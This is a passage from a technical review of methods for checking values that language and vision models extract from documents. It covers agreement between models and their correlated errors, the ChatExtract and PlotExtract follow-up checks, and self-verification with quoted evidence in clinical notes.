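Another way to loosen a filter is to accept near matches. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) scored how similar the outputs of different VLMs were instead of requiring identical outputs. For most of the 210 models they tested, the accepted answers became more accurate as the required similarity increased. Accepting near matches suits long transcriptions, where a misplaced comma hardly matters, but it is risky for single values, because 1,6 and 16 differ by only one character.

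*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a commercial invoice pipeline that can run several extraction models in parallel, raise the confidence of values they agree on and flag the rest for a person. But Gosmar and Zenezini don't measure what the voting contributes. They add the other components one at a time and get 92.5% of documents correct without human help. The headline figure of 98.5% includes human corrections.

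Models from different companies should have less in common than CENTURIA's pipelines. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3-VL, and Llama 4 Maverick with Grok 4, on French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. The pairs agreed on 80% and 75% of fields. Yi then dropped the columns of text on which the models did badly, judged partly by their agreement rate. Agreement rose to 88% and 86%, but only 60 of the 210 columns were left.

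Yi then had a person check one agreed field from each of these columns and found no errors. By the same calculation as for the immigration records, a random sample of 60 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. A separate test on one page, however, found an agreed error. The name "Taibout" was split across two lines, and Claude and Qwen both misread the hyphen as a faded letter and returned "Taitbout". Llama made the same mistake, but Grok read "Taihout", so the field went to a person, who chose "Taitbout". Both pairs now had the same wrong name, so the final comparison accepted it.

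## How often agreeing models are wrong together

When two models return the same value, either both are right or both have made the same mistake. The chance that an agreed value is correct is therefore

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{P(\text{both correct})}{P(\text{both correct}) + P(\text{both wrong with the same value})}$$

Suppose the firm runs two models on its invoices and each gets 90% of the totals right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of invoices and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If two wrong totals match one time in ten, the models agree on a wrong total for 0.1% of invoices. About 99.9% (81 / 81.1) of the totals they agree on are then correct.

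Errors are rarely independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both models. Suppose each model is still wrong on 10% of invoices, and both are wrong on 6%. Then each errs alone on 4%, and both are right on 86%. If they return the same wrong total in 60% of the joint errors, they agree on a wrong total for 3.6% of invoices. They therefore agree on 89.6% of invoices, and about 96.0% of the agreed totals (86 / 89.6) are correct.

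The table also includes the two intermediate cases. Here the false acceptance rate is the share of one model's wrong totals that the other model also produces.

| Both models wrong | Same value when both are wrong | Models agree | Agreed values correct | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 81.1% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1% | 60% | 81.6% | 99.3% | 6% |
| 6% | 10% | 86.6% | 99.3% | 6% |
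| 6% | 60% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 36% |

About 1 in 800 agreed totals is wrong in the first row, compared with 1 in 25 in the last. The models also agree more often in the last row, so a firm without an answer key could easily mistake the higher agreement rate for better extraction.

### Two wrong models, one answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which has 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.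 In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but the effect was small, at 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. According to the published regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13 points more often on HELM and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This is a problem for a firm that wants to pair the best models from two companies. Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to being right and accurate models may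 favour them, as Kim and colleagues note.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

Choosing models from different families (lines of related models) can lower the correlation between errors without removing many shared ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a standard formula. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

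$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For the firm's two models this is 0.01 + 0.09$\rho$, so joint errors on 6% of invoices correspond to a correlation of about 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of classifier it rose slightly. About half of the shared errors came from the first term of the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair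 than to judge it by which families its models come from.

### One model agreeing with itself

A cheaper check is to run one model several times and keep the most common answer. But repeated answers from one model share its biases, as with the two passes over the immigration decisions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how far a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

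On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of these cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so keeping only the consistent ones lowered the error rate very little. The same filter helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, lowering its error rate from 48% to 36%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 repeated a wrong answer in at least 80% of its samples for every participant who ran it, even though they wrote their own prompts.

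The models are old, the questions are hard, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong. The course also did not record the exact model versions. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did but were no more accurate. Self-agreement still helped save compute. In a simulation, stopping once one answer had a clear majority used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate.

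Ding offers only an exploratory check on whether models from different providers share such errors. Three Claude models answered 46 of the same GPQA questions, with 10 samples each and no control over temperature. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. Chance would produce the same wrong choice in 27% to 38% of cases, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. The Opus result could well be due to chance, and the other two are based on very few questions, but all three are in line with the much larger HELM data.

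### What a third or ninth model adds

A firm might hope to solve the problem with more models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent voters:

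$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

However large $k$ becomes, the result can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. With two wrong labels to choose from, nine random picks would all match once in 256 times. But some of these errors may be defensible, because the answer key was a majority vote among 100 people who often disagreed.

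In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten models that judged other models' answers had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different providers. For the firm's two models, correlations of 0.21 and 0.39 would mean joint errors on 2.9% and 4.5% of invoices. If the models still gave the same wrong total in 60% of these cases, 98.0% and 96.9% of the agreed totals would be correct. The example with 96.0% is therefore slightly pessimistic.

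Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so voting could not have produced the right answer, whereas the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. Chen attributes this to some items that every model gets wrong. The invoice example shows how such items limit an agreement check. Suppose every model gets the total wrong on the same 5.8% of invoices, and each independently fails on 4.4% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 6.0% of invoices, as before, and four models are all wrong on 5.8%. If the models all give the same wrong total on 60% of the invoices that every model gets wrong, requiring four models to agree instead of two cuts coverage from 90% to 82%, while the accuracy of the agreed totals stays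 at about 96%.

Majority votes often do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that failed on the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen tried 455 combinations of three models, and on the harder of two test sets their votes averaged 10 points below the best member. But a firm needs an answer key to know which model is best, and it can send every disagreement to a person instead of letting the majority decide.

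### Disagreement as a warning

A second model can catch errors that the first model's own uncertainty misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, uncertainty scores based on five models separated right answers from wrong ones better than scores based on one model on all ten tasks. On CoQA, where models answer questions about a supplied passage, AUC rose by 0.14. Of the 80% of CoQA answers with the least uncertainty, 97.8% were correct with five models and 96.5% with one.

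The benefit was greatest when the first model was confidently wrong, and on tasks with a single correct answer that the models would phrase similarly. Dates and prices fit that description. Gains were smaller on questions about scientific papers, where different wordings can all be right, so free-text fields may produce many false alarms.

The second model can check the first model's answer without producing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the answer and measured the probability it assigned to each token. On the exam questions in MMLU, this measure had an AUC of 0.73 as a signal of correctness, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was less clear when the models had a text to read. On trivia questions with supporting passages, the measure beat the first model's uncertainty in only one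 of four selected model pairs, though the second model's general uncertainty did somewhat better.

Using different models can also improve a vote if the models are about equally accurate. Chen found that combining answers from three such models beat combining three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, although the advantage on mathematics was too small to be sure of. *LLMs as a Jury*, which argues for consensus, also treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition for consensus to work.

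*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which researchers found the first wrong translation that had passed the tests because a second model, which they were trying only to save money, gave a different result. Like Sharpton and colleagues, they trust disagreement more than agreement. In the last row of the invoice table, a disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and it exposes 64% of each model's errors. This makes a second run useful, even though the other 36% pass.

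### From exam questions to documents

Multiple-choice results apply only partly to extraction. When a question has three wrong options, two models that each pick a wrong one at random will agree a third of the time, but two models that misread an invoice total at random would almost never return the same number.

The multiple-choice format also creates some shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions with the options in different orders. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern in which questions the models got right or wrong together followed the letter of the correct answer. Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. An extracted price has no answer letter, but a schema with a closed list of options might bring back some of this effect.

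Joint errors become more common when models can't guess from a list of options. Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all the models failed on 10 questions (12.7%), as graded by a panel of models. This count includes questions on which the models being tested gave different wrong answers. In the agreement formula, open answers therefore probably raise the rate of joint errors but lower the share of those errors in which the models give the same wrong answer. Multiple-choice tests can't show which effect is larger for a given field.

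Documents, like exams, also contain plausible wrong answers. An invoice may print the amount before tax just above the total, and models may fill in a missing due date by adding thirty days to the invoice date. Two models can therefore make the same mistake even if they share no training data. The best direct evidence on extraction comes from the pottery archive, where 98.7% of unanimous values were correct, but that figure covers only one archive and one set of pipelines.

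Software around the models can make them wrong together, just as a misleading page can. In the study of company filings, Gun changed one rule that applied to all four models, so that limits found in attached loan contracts counted as well as those in the main report. Each model's share of filings with a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, because comparing two outputs doesn't reveal an error they share. The share of filings that disclosed a limit appeared to have risen by about 13 points since the early 2000s when the attachments were excluded, but by less than 8 when they were included.

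### Why a VLM is not automatically independent

An image route avoids some transcription errors, but it doesn't make the second extraction independent. A VLM has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which generates the answer from those numbers and the prompt. That language model may be closely related to the one used on the text route. On HELM's text questions, a Llama 3.2 vision model and the text-only Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

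Even unrelated language models have learned similar expectations from similar text, and VLMs sometimes answer from these instead of from the image. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions with images, tested five commercial VLMs with and without the images. On average, 42% of a model's wrong answers with the image matched its answers without it. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors, but 47% of them matched. Some matches would occur by chance on multiple-choice questions. Still, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) found, across nine VLMs, that wrong answers depended more on expectations from language than right ones did.

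A better image encoder may not solve this. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two older VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects. They estimate that in 84% of one model's errors and 70% of the other's, the model had encoded the visual information it needed but failed to use it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained VLMs, with different image encoders, ignored the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

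*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 open VLMs from 8 families on three sets of image questions, one of which requires reading text in photographs. The 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set. On general image questions, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), however, found low error correlations between VLMs of different architectures on college-level questions. The two studies used different models and tests, and neither measured extraction from documents.

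For the firm, the source of an error matters more than the number of extraction routes. If transcription software drops a decimal point from the total, a VLM that reads the page itself has a good chance of producing a different total. But if the page has no due date and a model invents one, a VLM may well invent the same date.

### Finding the errors that agreement hides

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time. For an invoice, such a pair could be "This invoice gives a due date" and "This invoice gives no due date". Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error.

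This gives a minimum for the shared error rate, but the true rate can be much higher. On three of the test sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% of them false. The method misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

With open-weight models, you can also look for shared errors in the activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that takes the claims two models both accepted and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only about 0.65 on new datasets, so a detector trained on invoices might be of little use on contracts. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better one alone. Nobody has yet tested Gorbett and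 colleagues' detector on extracted values.

The firm can measure accuracy more directly by checking a random sample of agreed values against the documents. In 300 agreed totals, it should expect about 12 errors if the true accuracy is 96.0%, and most likely none if it is 99.9%. This check estimates the same accuracy as the agreement formula, without assuming anything about how the models' errors are correlated.

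## Yes-or-no follow-up questions: the ChatExtract experiments

The materials scientists Maciej Polak and Dane Morgan wanted a model to do the time-consuming work of checking extracted values against their source documents. Their earlier extraction method had cut their reading by about 99%, according to their university, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but Polak still checked the resulting tables by hand. ChatExtract, which they first described in March 2023, replaces that check with yes-or-no questions to the model that extracted the values.

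### From one sentence to six questions

ChatExtract searches research papers for one property at a time and records each result as a material, a value and a unit. For example, a sentence might give the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to conduct electricity, as 3.4 electronvolts (eV) for zinc oxide and 1.1 eV for silicon. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these two materials to illustrate a wrong pairing, in which a model returns 1.1 eV for zinc oxide and 3.4 eV for silicon. A text search wouldn't catch this error because both values appear in the sentence.

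The prompts run in this order:

1. The model reads the sentence alone and answers whether it gives a value for the band gap. Most sentences don't and need only this prompt. For the others, the software adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, which often contain the material's name.
2. The model answers whether the passage gives more than one value. If there is only one, separate prompts ask for the value, the unit and the material. Each allows the answer "None", which discards the passage, and no follow-up questions come after them.
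3. If there are several values, as here, the model puts them in a table with one row for each.
4. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each cell of the table. A single "no" discards the sentence with all its values.

The example takes nine prompts, six of them follow-ups. A follow-up might be "The table may contain mistakes. Is 1.1 eV the band gap of zinc oxide in the following text?", with the passage after it. The warning is meant to make the model reread the text instead of repeating the table's answer. Polak and Morgan include the passage each time because the model attends less to its details as the conversation gets longer. They chose their wording by trial and error, and found that describing the property in more detail usually made the results worse.

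### The bulk-modulus test

The main test used the hand-labelled sentences on bulk modulus. Bulk modulus is a hard case because the same papers report other measures of stiffness with similar names and the same units. The 100 sentences with data contained 179 data points. The other 9,164 sentences had no data, and a simple filter removed those without a number, which left 1,912 of them for the model to read.

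The table shows what the follow-ups changed. The counts are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

| Run | Correct values | False values, passages with data | False values, passages without data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no follow-ups | 177 | 1 | 237 | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4, follow-ups | 157 | 0 | 16 | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5, no follow-ups | 140 | 7 | 381 | 26.5% | 78.2% |
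| GPT-3.5, follow-ups | 117 | 2 | 48 | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5, follow-ups, no conversation history | 98 | 9 | 33 | 70.0% | 54.7% |

With GPT-4, the follow-up questions cut the number of false values from about 238 to 16, a false acceptance rate of 7%, but also removed about 20 correct ones. GPT-4's tables were nearly perfect before any checking when the passage gave a bulk modulus, so almost all of the gain came from passages with no data.

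Polak and Morgan describe the false values from passages with no data to extract as hallucinations. All 1,912 sentences contained a number, so some of these values may have been misreadings, such as a shear modulus returned as the bulk modulus. The published results don't separate misreadings from hallucinations.

In the first version of the paper, Polak and Morgan used an older model, the ChatGPT of early 2023. The follow-up questions raised its precision from 80.2% to 100% even on passages with data. That version's test set had only 100 sentences without data, and the model rejected all of them at the relevance check. Overall precision was therefore also 100%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 later achieved on a test with many more sentences without data.

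The comparison may overstate the effect of the follow-ups. In the first version, the run without them sent every passage straight to the table prompt, even those with a single value, and the description of the later run suggests the same. A passage with no value therefore skipped both the follow-ups and the separate questions about value, unit and material, and either set of questions could have prevented a false value. Polak and Morgan also didn't test follow-ups with neutral wording, so it's unclear how much the warning about mistakes adds to asking again.

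### Where the correct values went

All 20 correct values that GPT-4 lost with follow-up questions came from passages with several values. The percentages imply that such passages contained 127 data points, of which the model extracted 125 without follow-ups and 105 with them.

The rule that one "no" discards the whole sentence probably explains much of this. These sentences had between two and three values on average, so a typical one faced about eight questions. If the model wrongly answered "no" to just 2% of the questions, independently each time, the chance of losing a typical sentence would be

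$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

The actual loss was 20 of 125 values, or 16%. Discarding only the row with the rejected cell would probably save some of them, and so would sending rejected sentences to a person.

Polak and Morgan also ran GPT-3.5 with a new conversation for every prompt, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Overall precision hardly changed (70.1% with the conversation history, 70.0% without), although they conclude that the history improves both precision and recall. Precision stayed about the same because two effects cancelled out. Without the history, the number of false values in passages with data rose from about 2 to 9, perhaps because the model matched some values with the wrong materials. In passages without data, it fell from about 48 to 33, perhaps because the model was less likely to repeat earlier answers it couldn't see. Polak and Morgan didn't repeat this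 run with GPT-4.

### A database of cooling rates

In a full-scale test, Polak and Morgan used ChatExtract to collect critical cooling rates from 684 papers containing 110,126 sentences. The critical cooling rate is the slowest rate at which a molten alloy hardens into a glass instead of crystallizing. An experienced researcher compiled an answer key from the same papers, using text searches and an earlier database.

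| Version of the database | Entries in the key | Entries from ChatExtract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 721 | 634 | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Without repeats from the same paper | 637 | 553 | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Standardised | 313 | 286 | 91.9% | 84.2% |

The raw entries include every mention of a critical cooling rate, however vague. Many papers give a range or a limit, or refer to a whole family of alloys, and most of the errors were in these entries. ChatExtract returned "0.1" where the text had "<0.1", "10" for "10–100", and "metallic glasses" for "Zr-based metallic glasses". The standardised version keeps only exact values for alloys with a known composition. Precision rose because standardising removed more than half of the entries, including most of the difficult ones, from both lists. Standardising also took some manual work.

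Some of these errors can survive standardisation. If ChatExtract records "<0.1" as "0.1" for a specific alloy, the result looks like an exact value and stays in its list, while the true entry is removed from the key. Such errors may account for some of the roughly 23 wrong entries among the 286. A yes-or-no question about the value is unlikely to catch them, because 0.1 does appear in the text.

Polak and Morgan skip the follow-ups for values in tables, where rows and columns already connect each value to its material. In the bulk-modulus papers, table extraction had a precision of 91% and a recall of 89%, and nearly all errors came from tables that lost their layout when software converted them to plain text. Tables supplied about half of the 557 data points in the final cooling-rate database. The database covers 217 alloys, compared with 77 in the largest earlier database compiled by hand.

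### PropertyExtractor

*Dynamic In-context Learning with Conversational Models for Data Extraction* (Ekuma, 2024) describes PropertyExtractor, a tool that keeps ChatExtract's relevance check and doubt-inducing questions. It also adds to the prompt, as examples, three recent extractions that it rated as accurate. With GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro, it reached a precision of about 96% and a recall of 94% when extracting the thickness of two-dimensional materials, such as graphene.

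These figures are higher than ChatExtract's, but the task was probably easier. Ekuma found relevant data in around 13% of sentences, against about 1% in Polak and Morgan's papers, so there was much less text without relevant data from which to extract false values. The examples are also a risk, because an extraction that the tool wrongly accepts can become an example for the next few passages.

### Redrawing a chart to check it

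Polak and Morgan (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, adapted the method to charts. Their system, PlotExtract, gives a chart to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may answer that the chart contains no readable data. Otherwise, the model lists the data points and writes a program that redraws the chart from them. The software then starts a new conversation, so the model, unlike in ChatExtract, no longer has its earlier answers. It shows the model both images and asks whether they represent the same or almost the same data, allowing only yes or no as an answer.

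The test used 150 charts, 100 artificial and 50 from published papers. Of these, 16 were unreadable even for a person. PlotExtract rejected all 16, along with 18 of the 134 readable charts. With only 16 unreadable charts in the test, the true rate at which PlotExtract accepts such charts could still be as high as 17%. Polak and Morgan note that the wrong rejections nearly always happened at the final comparison, after the data had been extracted, so a person can check those charts and recover the data.

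On the published charts, 91.7% of the extracted points matched a point in the original, and 91.3% of the original points matched an extracted point. The matching procedure pairs each point with its nearest neighbour, so these figures mostly reflect extra and missing points. The average position error was a little under 3% of the range on each axis.

The comparison covers the whole chart, so it may well miss small misreadings. When the horizontal positions of the points were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, the model very often returned 4 instead of 4.1 because it continued the pattern. This error moves the point on the redrawn chart by less than 2% of the axis length, which could easily count as "almost the same". The final question is better suited to catching a missing curve or a wrong axis.

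### Figure extraction without a second question

Newer VLMs can read many charts accurately in one pass. In *Beyond Text and Tables*, Roy, Grisan and colleagues (2026) added figure reading to ComProScanner, a system that finds and downloads papers and builds a database of materials and their properties. They tested four VLMs on 50 articles about ceramics that produce a voltage under pressure. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.97, and GPT-5.1 had 0.72. They describe no yes-or-no check on the extracted values.

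Before extraction, ComProScanner has a model answer yes or no on whether the article's text contains the property. If the model answers no, a VLM looks at the saved figures and can change the answer to yes. This figure check prevents omissions by recovering articles that would otherwise count as empty, whereas ChatExtract's follow-ups remove false values. Roy and colleagues chose only articles with relevant figures, so their results give little evidence of how often the VLMs would invent data from irrelevant ones.

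*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine VLMs on 300 artificial charts with a two-sentence prompt. Their F1 ranged from 79.1% for Mistral Large 3 to 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. This measure accepts any number within 5% of the true one and ignores which curve or bar it belongs to, so it would not detect a swap like the one between zinc oxide and silicon. Carstensen still advises users to check every extracted value against the figure.

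### Whether current models need the follow-ups

Ning and colleagues came closest to repeating ChatExtract independently. They used it to find band gaps in 200 randomly chosen materials science papers, only 37 of which contained any, with 220 values in total. They ran three open-weight models instead of GPT-4 and adapted the prompts slightly.

| Model | Values extracted | Correct | Precision | Recall | Empty papers left empty |
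|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 424 | 29 | 7% | 13% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 25 | 48% | 11% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99 | 43 | 43% | 20% | 97% |

The two newer models rarely returned anything from a paper without band gaps, so most of Qwen's 56 errors must have come from papers that did report them. Across all twelve systems, the most common error was a number from the paper that was not a band gap, followed by a real material for which the paper gave no band gap. The scoring was strict enough that "1.4" counted as wrong where the paper had "~1.4".

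Recall was low partly because ChatExtract reads a few sentences at a time. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same criticism of methods built on short groups of sentences. As Ning and colleagues ran it, ChatExtract couldn't read tables, which held 82 of the 220 values, and for 70 values the necessary information was spread over several sentences. Follow-up questions can't recover values missed for these reasons.

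Current models can read a whole paper at once. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) compared single extractions by such models with KnowMat2, a system that extracts and validates three times using several models. The test had 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys. KnowMat2 running on GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.43 and cost $19.40. GPT-5.2 alone, with a program that sent format errors back to it, scored 0.73 and cost $4.99. The best system, a coding agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.80.

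Chong and Colindres attribute KnowMat2's low score to its records, which identify each material by its composition. One of the papers describes two samples with the same composition, made under different pressures, and these records give no way to distinguish them. Asking whether each value appears in the paper wouldn't fix that, so the low score doesn't show that validation is useless.

None of these studies tested a current model with and without follow-ups on text that contains few values to extract, which is where GPT-4 gained the most. The GPT-4 results suggest that follow-ups stop being worthwhile once a model extracts few false values. With GPT-4, the follow-ups removed about 93% of the false values and 11% of the correct ones. Suppose a newer model extracts the same 177 correct values but only 10 false ones, for a precision of 95%. At the same rates, follow-ups would remove about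 9 false values and 20 correct ones, which is a poor trade unless a person reviews the rejected values.

Current models are not always that reliable. In the prescription benchmark, models from 2026 still filled 7% to 21% of the absent fields. The firm could measure its own rate by running the extraction, without follow-ups, on a few hundred invoices that have no due date. If the model returns dates for many of them, the follow-up questions are probably worth adding.

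## Clinical notes and trial reports: evidence quotes, self-review and pooled models

ChatExtract's follow-up questions can remove a wrong value but can't find a missing one. In a list of a patient's diagnoses, a missing entry may do as much harm as a false one. In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to correct both kinds of error by prompting the same model again. They used GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, so their scores are out of date, but later systems still use the same steps.

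### Four passes over one note

Gero and colleagues illustrate the method with a clinical note that supports two diagnoses, hypertension and a mass on the right adrenal gland.

1. Extraction: the model lists the diagnoses in the note. It returns only hypertension.
2. Omission: the model looks for anything its list lacks. It adds the adrenal mass, but also liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver).
3. Evidence: the model quotes a passage from the note for each item. The passage for liver fibrosis shows that the doctors had ruled it out.
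4. Pruning: the model removes whatever the evidence doesn't support, here liver fibrosis.

The note mentions liver fibrosis, so the false diagnosis is a misreading rather than a fabrication, and a text search for the term would have accepted it. In this example, the method's omission step introduced the error, which the method then had to correct.

### What the extra steps gained

The tasks were to list the treatment groups in 100 trial abstracts, the medications in 105 short pieces of clinical text, and the diagnosis and procedure codes for 500 hospital records. The codes don't appear in the notes, so the model also has to know the coding system.

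Gero and colleagues report a mean gain of 0.056 in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but the 15 comparisons in their results table average 0.035. The difference may be due to a task missing from the table, labelling each medication as active, discontinued or neither, on which GPT-4 gained more than 0.3. The largest gains in the table, 0.063 to 0.114, were for extracting treatment groups. The other 12 comparisons average 0.019.

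Gero and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table below shows the results for medication names with GPT-3.5, the best model on this task. The last two columns convert the scores into approximate counts for notes containing 1,000 medication names.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 928 | 71 |
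| With omission step | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 | 946 | 128 |
| With pruning | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 916 | 49 |
| All four steps | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 928 | 57 |

The omission step found 18 more real names but also added 57 false ones. Pruning alone removed 22 false names and 12 correct ones. Together, the steps left recall unchanged and removed 14 of the 71 false names. This is a small gain for several extra prompts per note, because the first extraction was already good.

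Self-review helped more on one set of diagnosis codes, where GPT-4's first extraction had a recall of only 0.448. The omission step raised recall to 0.501 without lowering precision, and all four steps together raised F1 from 0.487 to 0.533.

Pruning kept more false items than ChatExtract's yes-or-no questions, but it also kept more correct ones. About 57 of the 128 false medication names present after the omission step survived pruning. That is a false acceptance rate of roughly 45%, compared with 7% for ChatExtract with GPT-4. Pruning removed only about 2% of the correct names, while ChatExtract removed 11%. The tasks and models differ too much to say which kind of question works better.

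A single prompt containing all the instructions performed slightly worse than the plain extraction prompt, so the gains seem to depend on using separate prompts.

### Letting a program check the quotation

In this method, the same model supplies the evidence and judges it, but a program can do part of the judging. The model returns a verbatim quotation with each value, and the program searches the source for it. If the quotation isn't found, the program rejects the value or sends it to a person. This check gives the same result every time and needs very little computation.

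Searching the source for the quotation catches invented text. If a model gives the invoice's missing due date as 2 April 2026 and quotes "Due date: 2 April 2026", the search finds no such line. But if the model instead quotes a real line, such as the one with the issue date, the quotation passes. Checking whether the quotation contains the value would catch this error, but it would also reject correctly inferred dates, as would searching the whole page for the value.

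Neither test catches liver fibrosis, because the note contains those words. The model also determines where a quotation begins and ends. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting the shortest exact piece of a note that documents a given fact. For a diagnosis, that piece may be the name of the disease without the words that rule it out. Asking for the whole sentence is safer, at least if a person or another model will read it.

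Gero and colleagues compared the model's quotations with passages that human annotators had marked in the trial abstracts. They found that 93% of GPT-4's quotations overlapped with a marked passage. This is good evidence that the model found the right passages, but an overlap doesn't establish that the quotation supports the extracted item.

Exact matching also raises false alarms. In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, a program failed to find 29 of the supporting passages that GPT-4 Turbo and Elicit had returned, but researchers searching by hand found 28 of them in the papers. In the study of company filings, a page header in the middle of a sentence caused the same kind of failure. A program should therefore ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and hyphens, and a failed match should usually prompt a check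 of the page rather than deletion of the value.

### A protocol built on quotations

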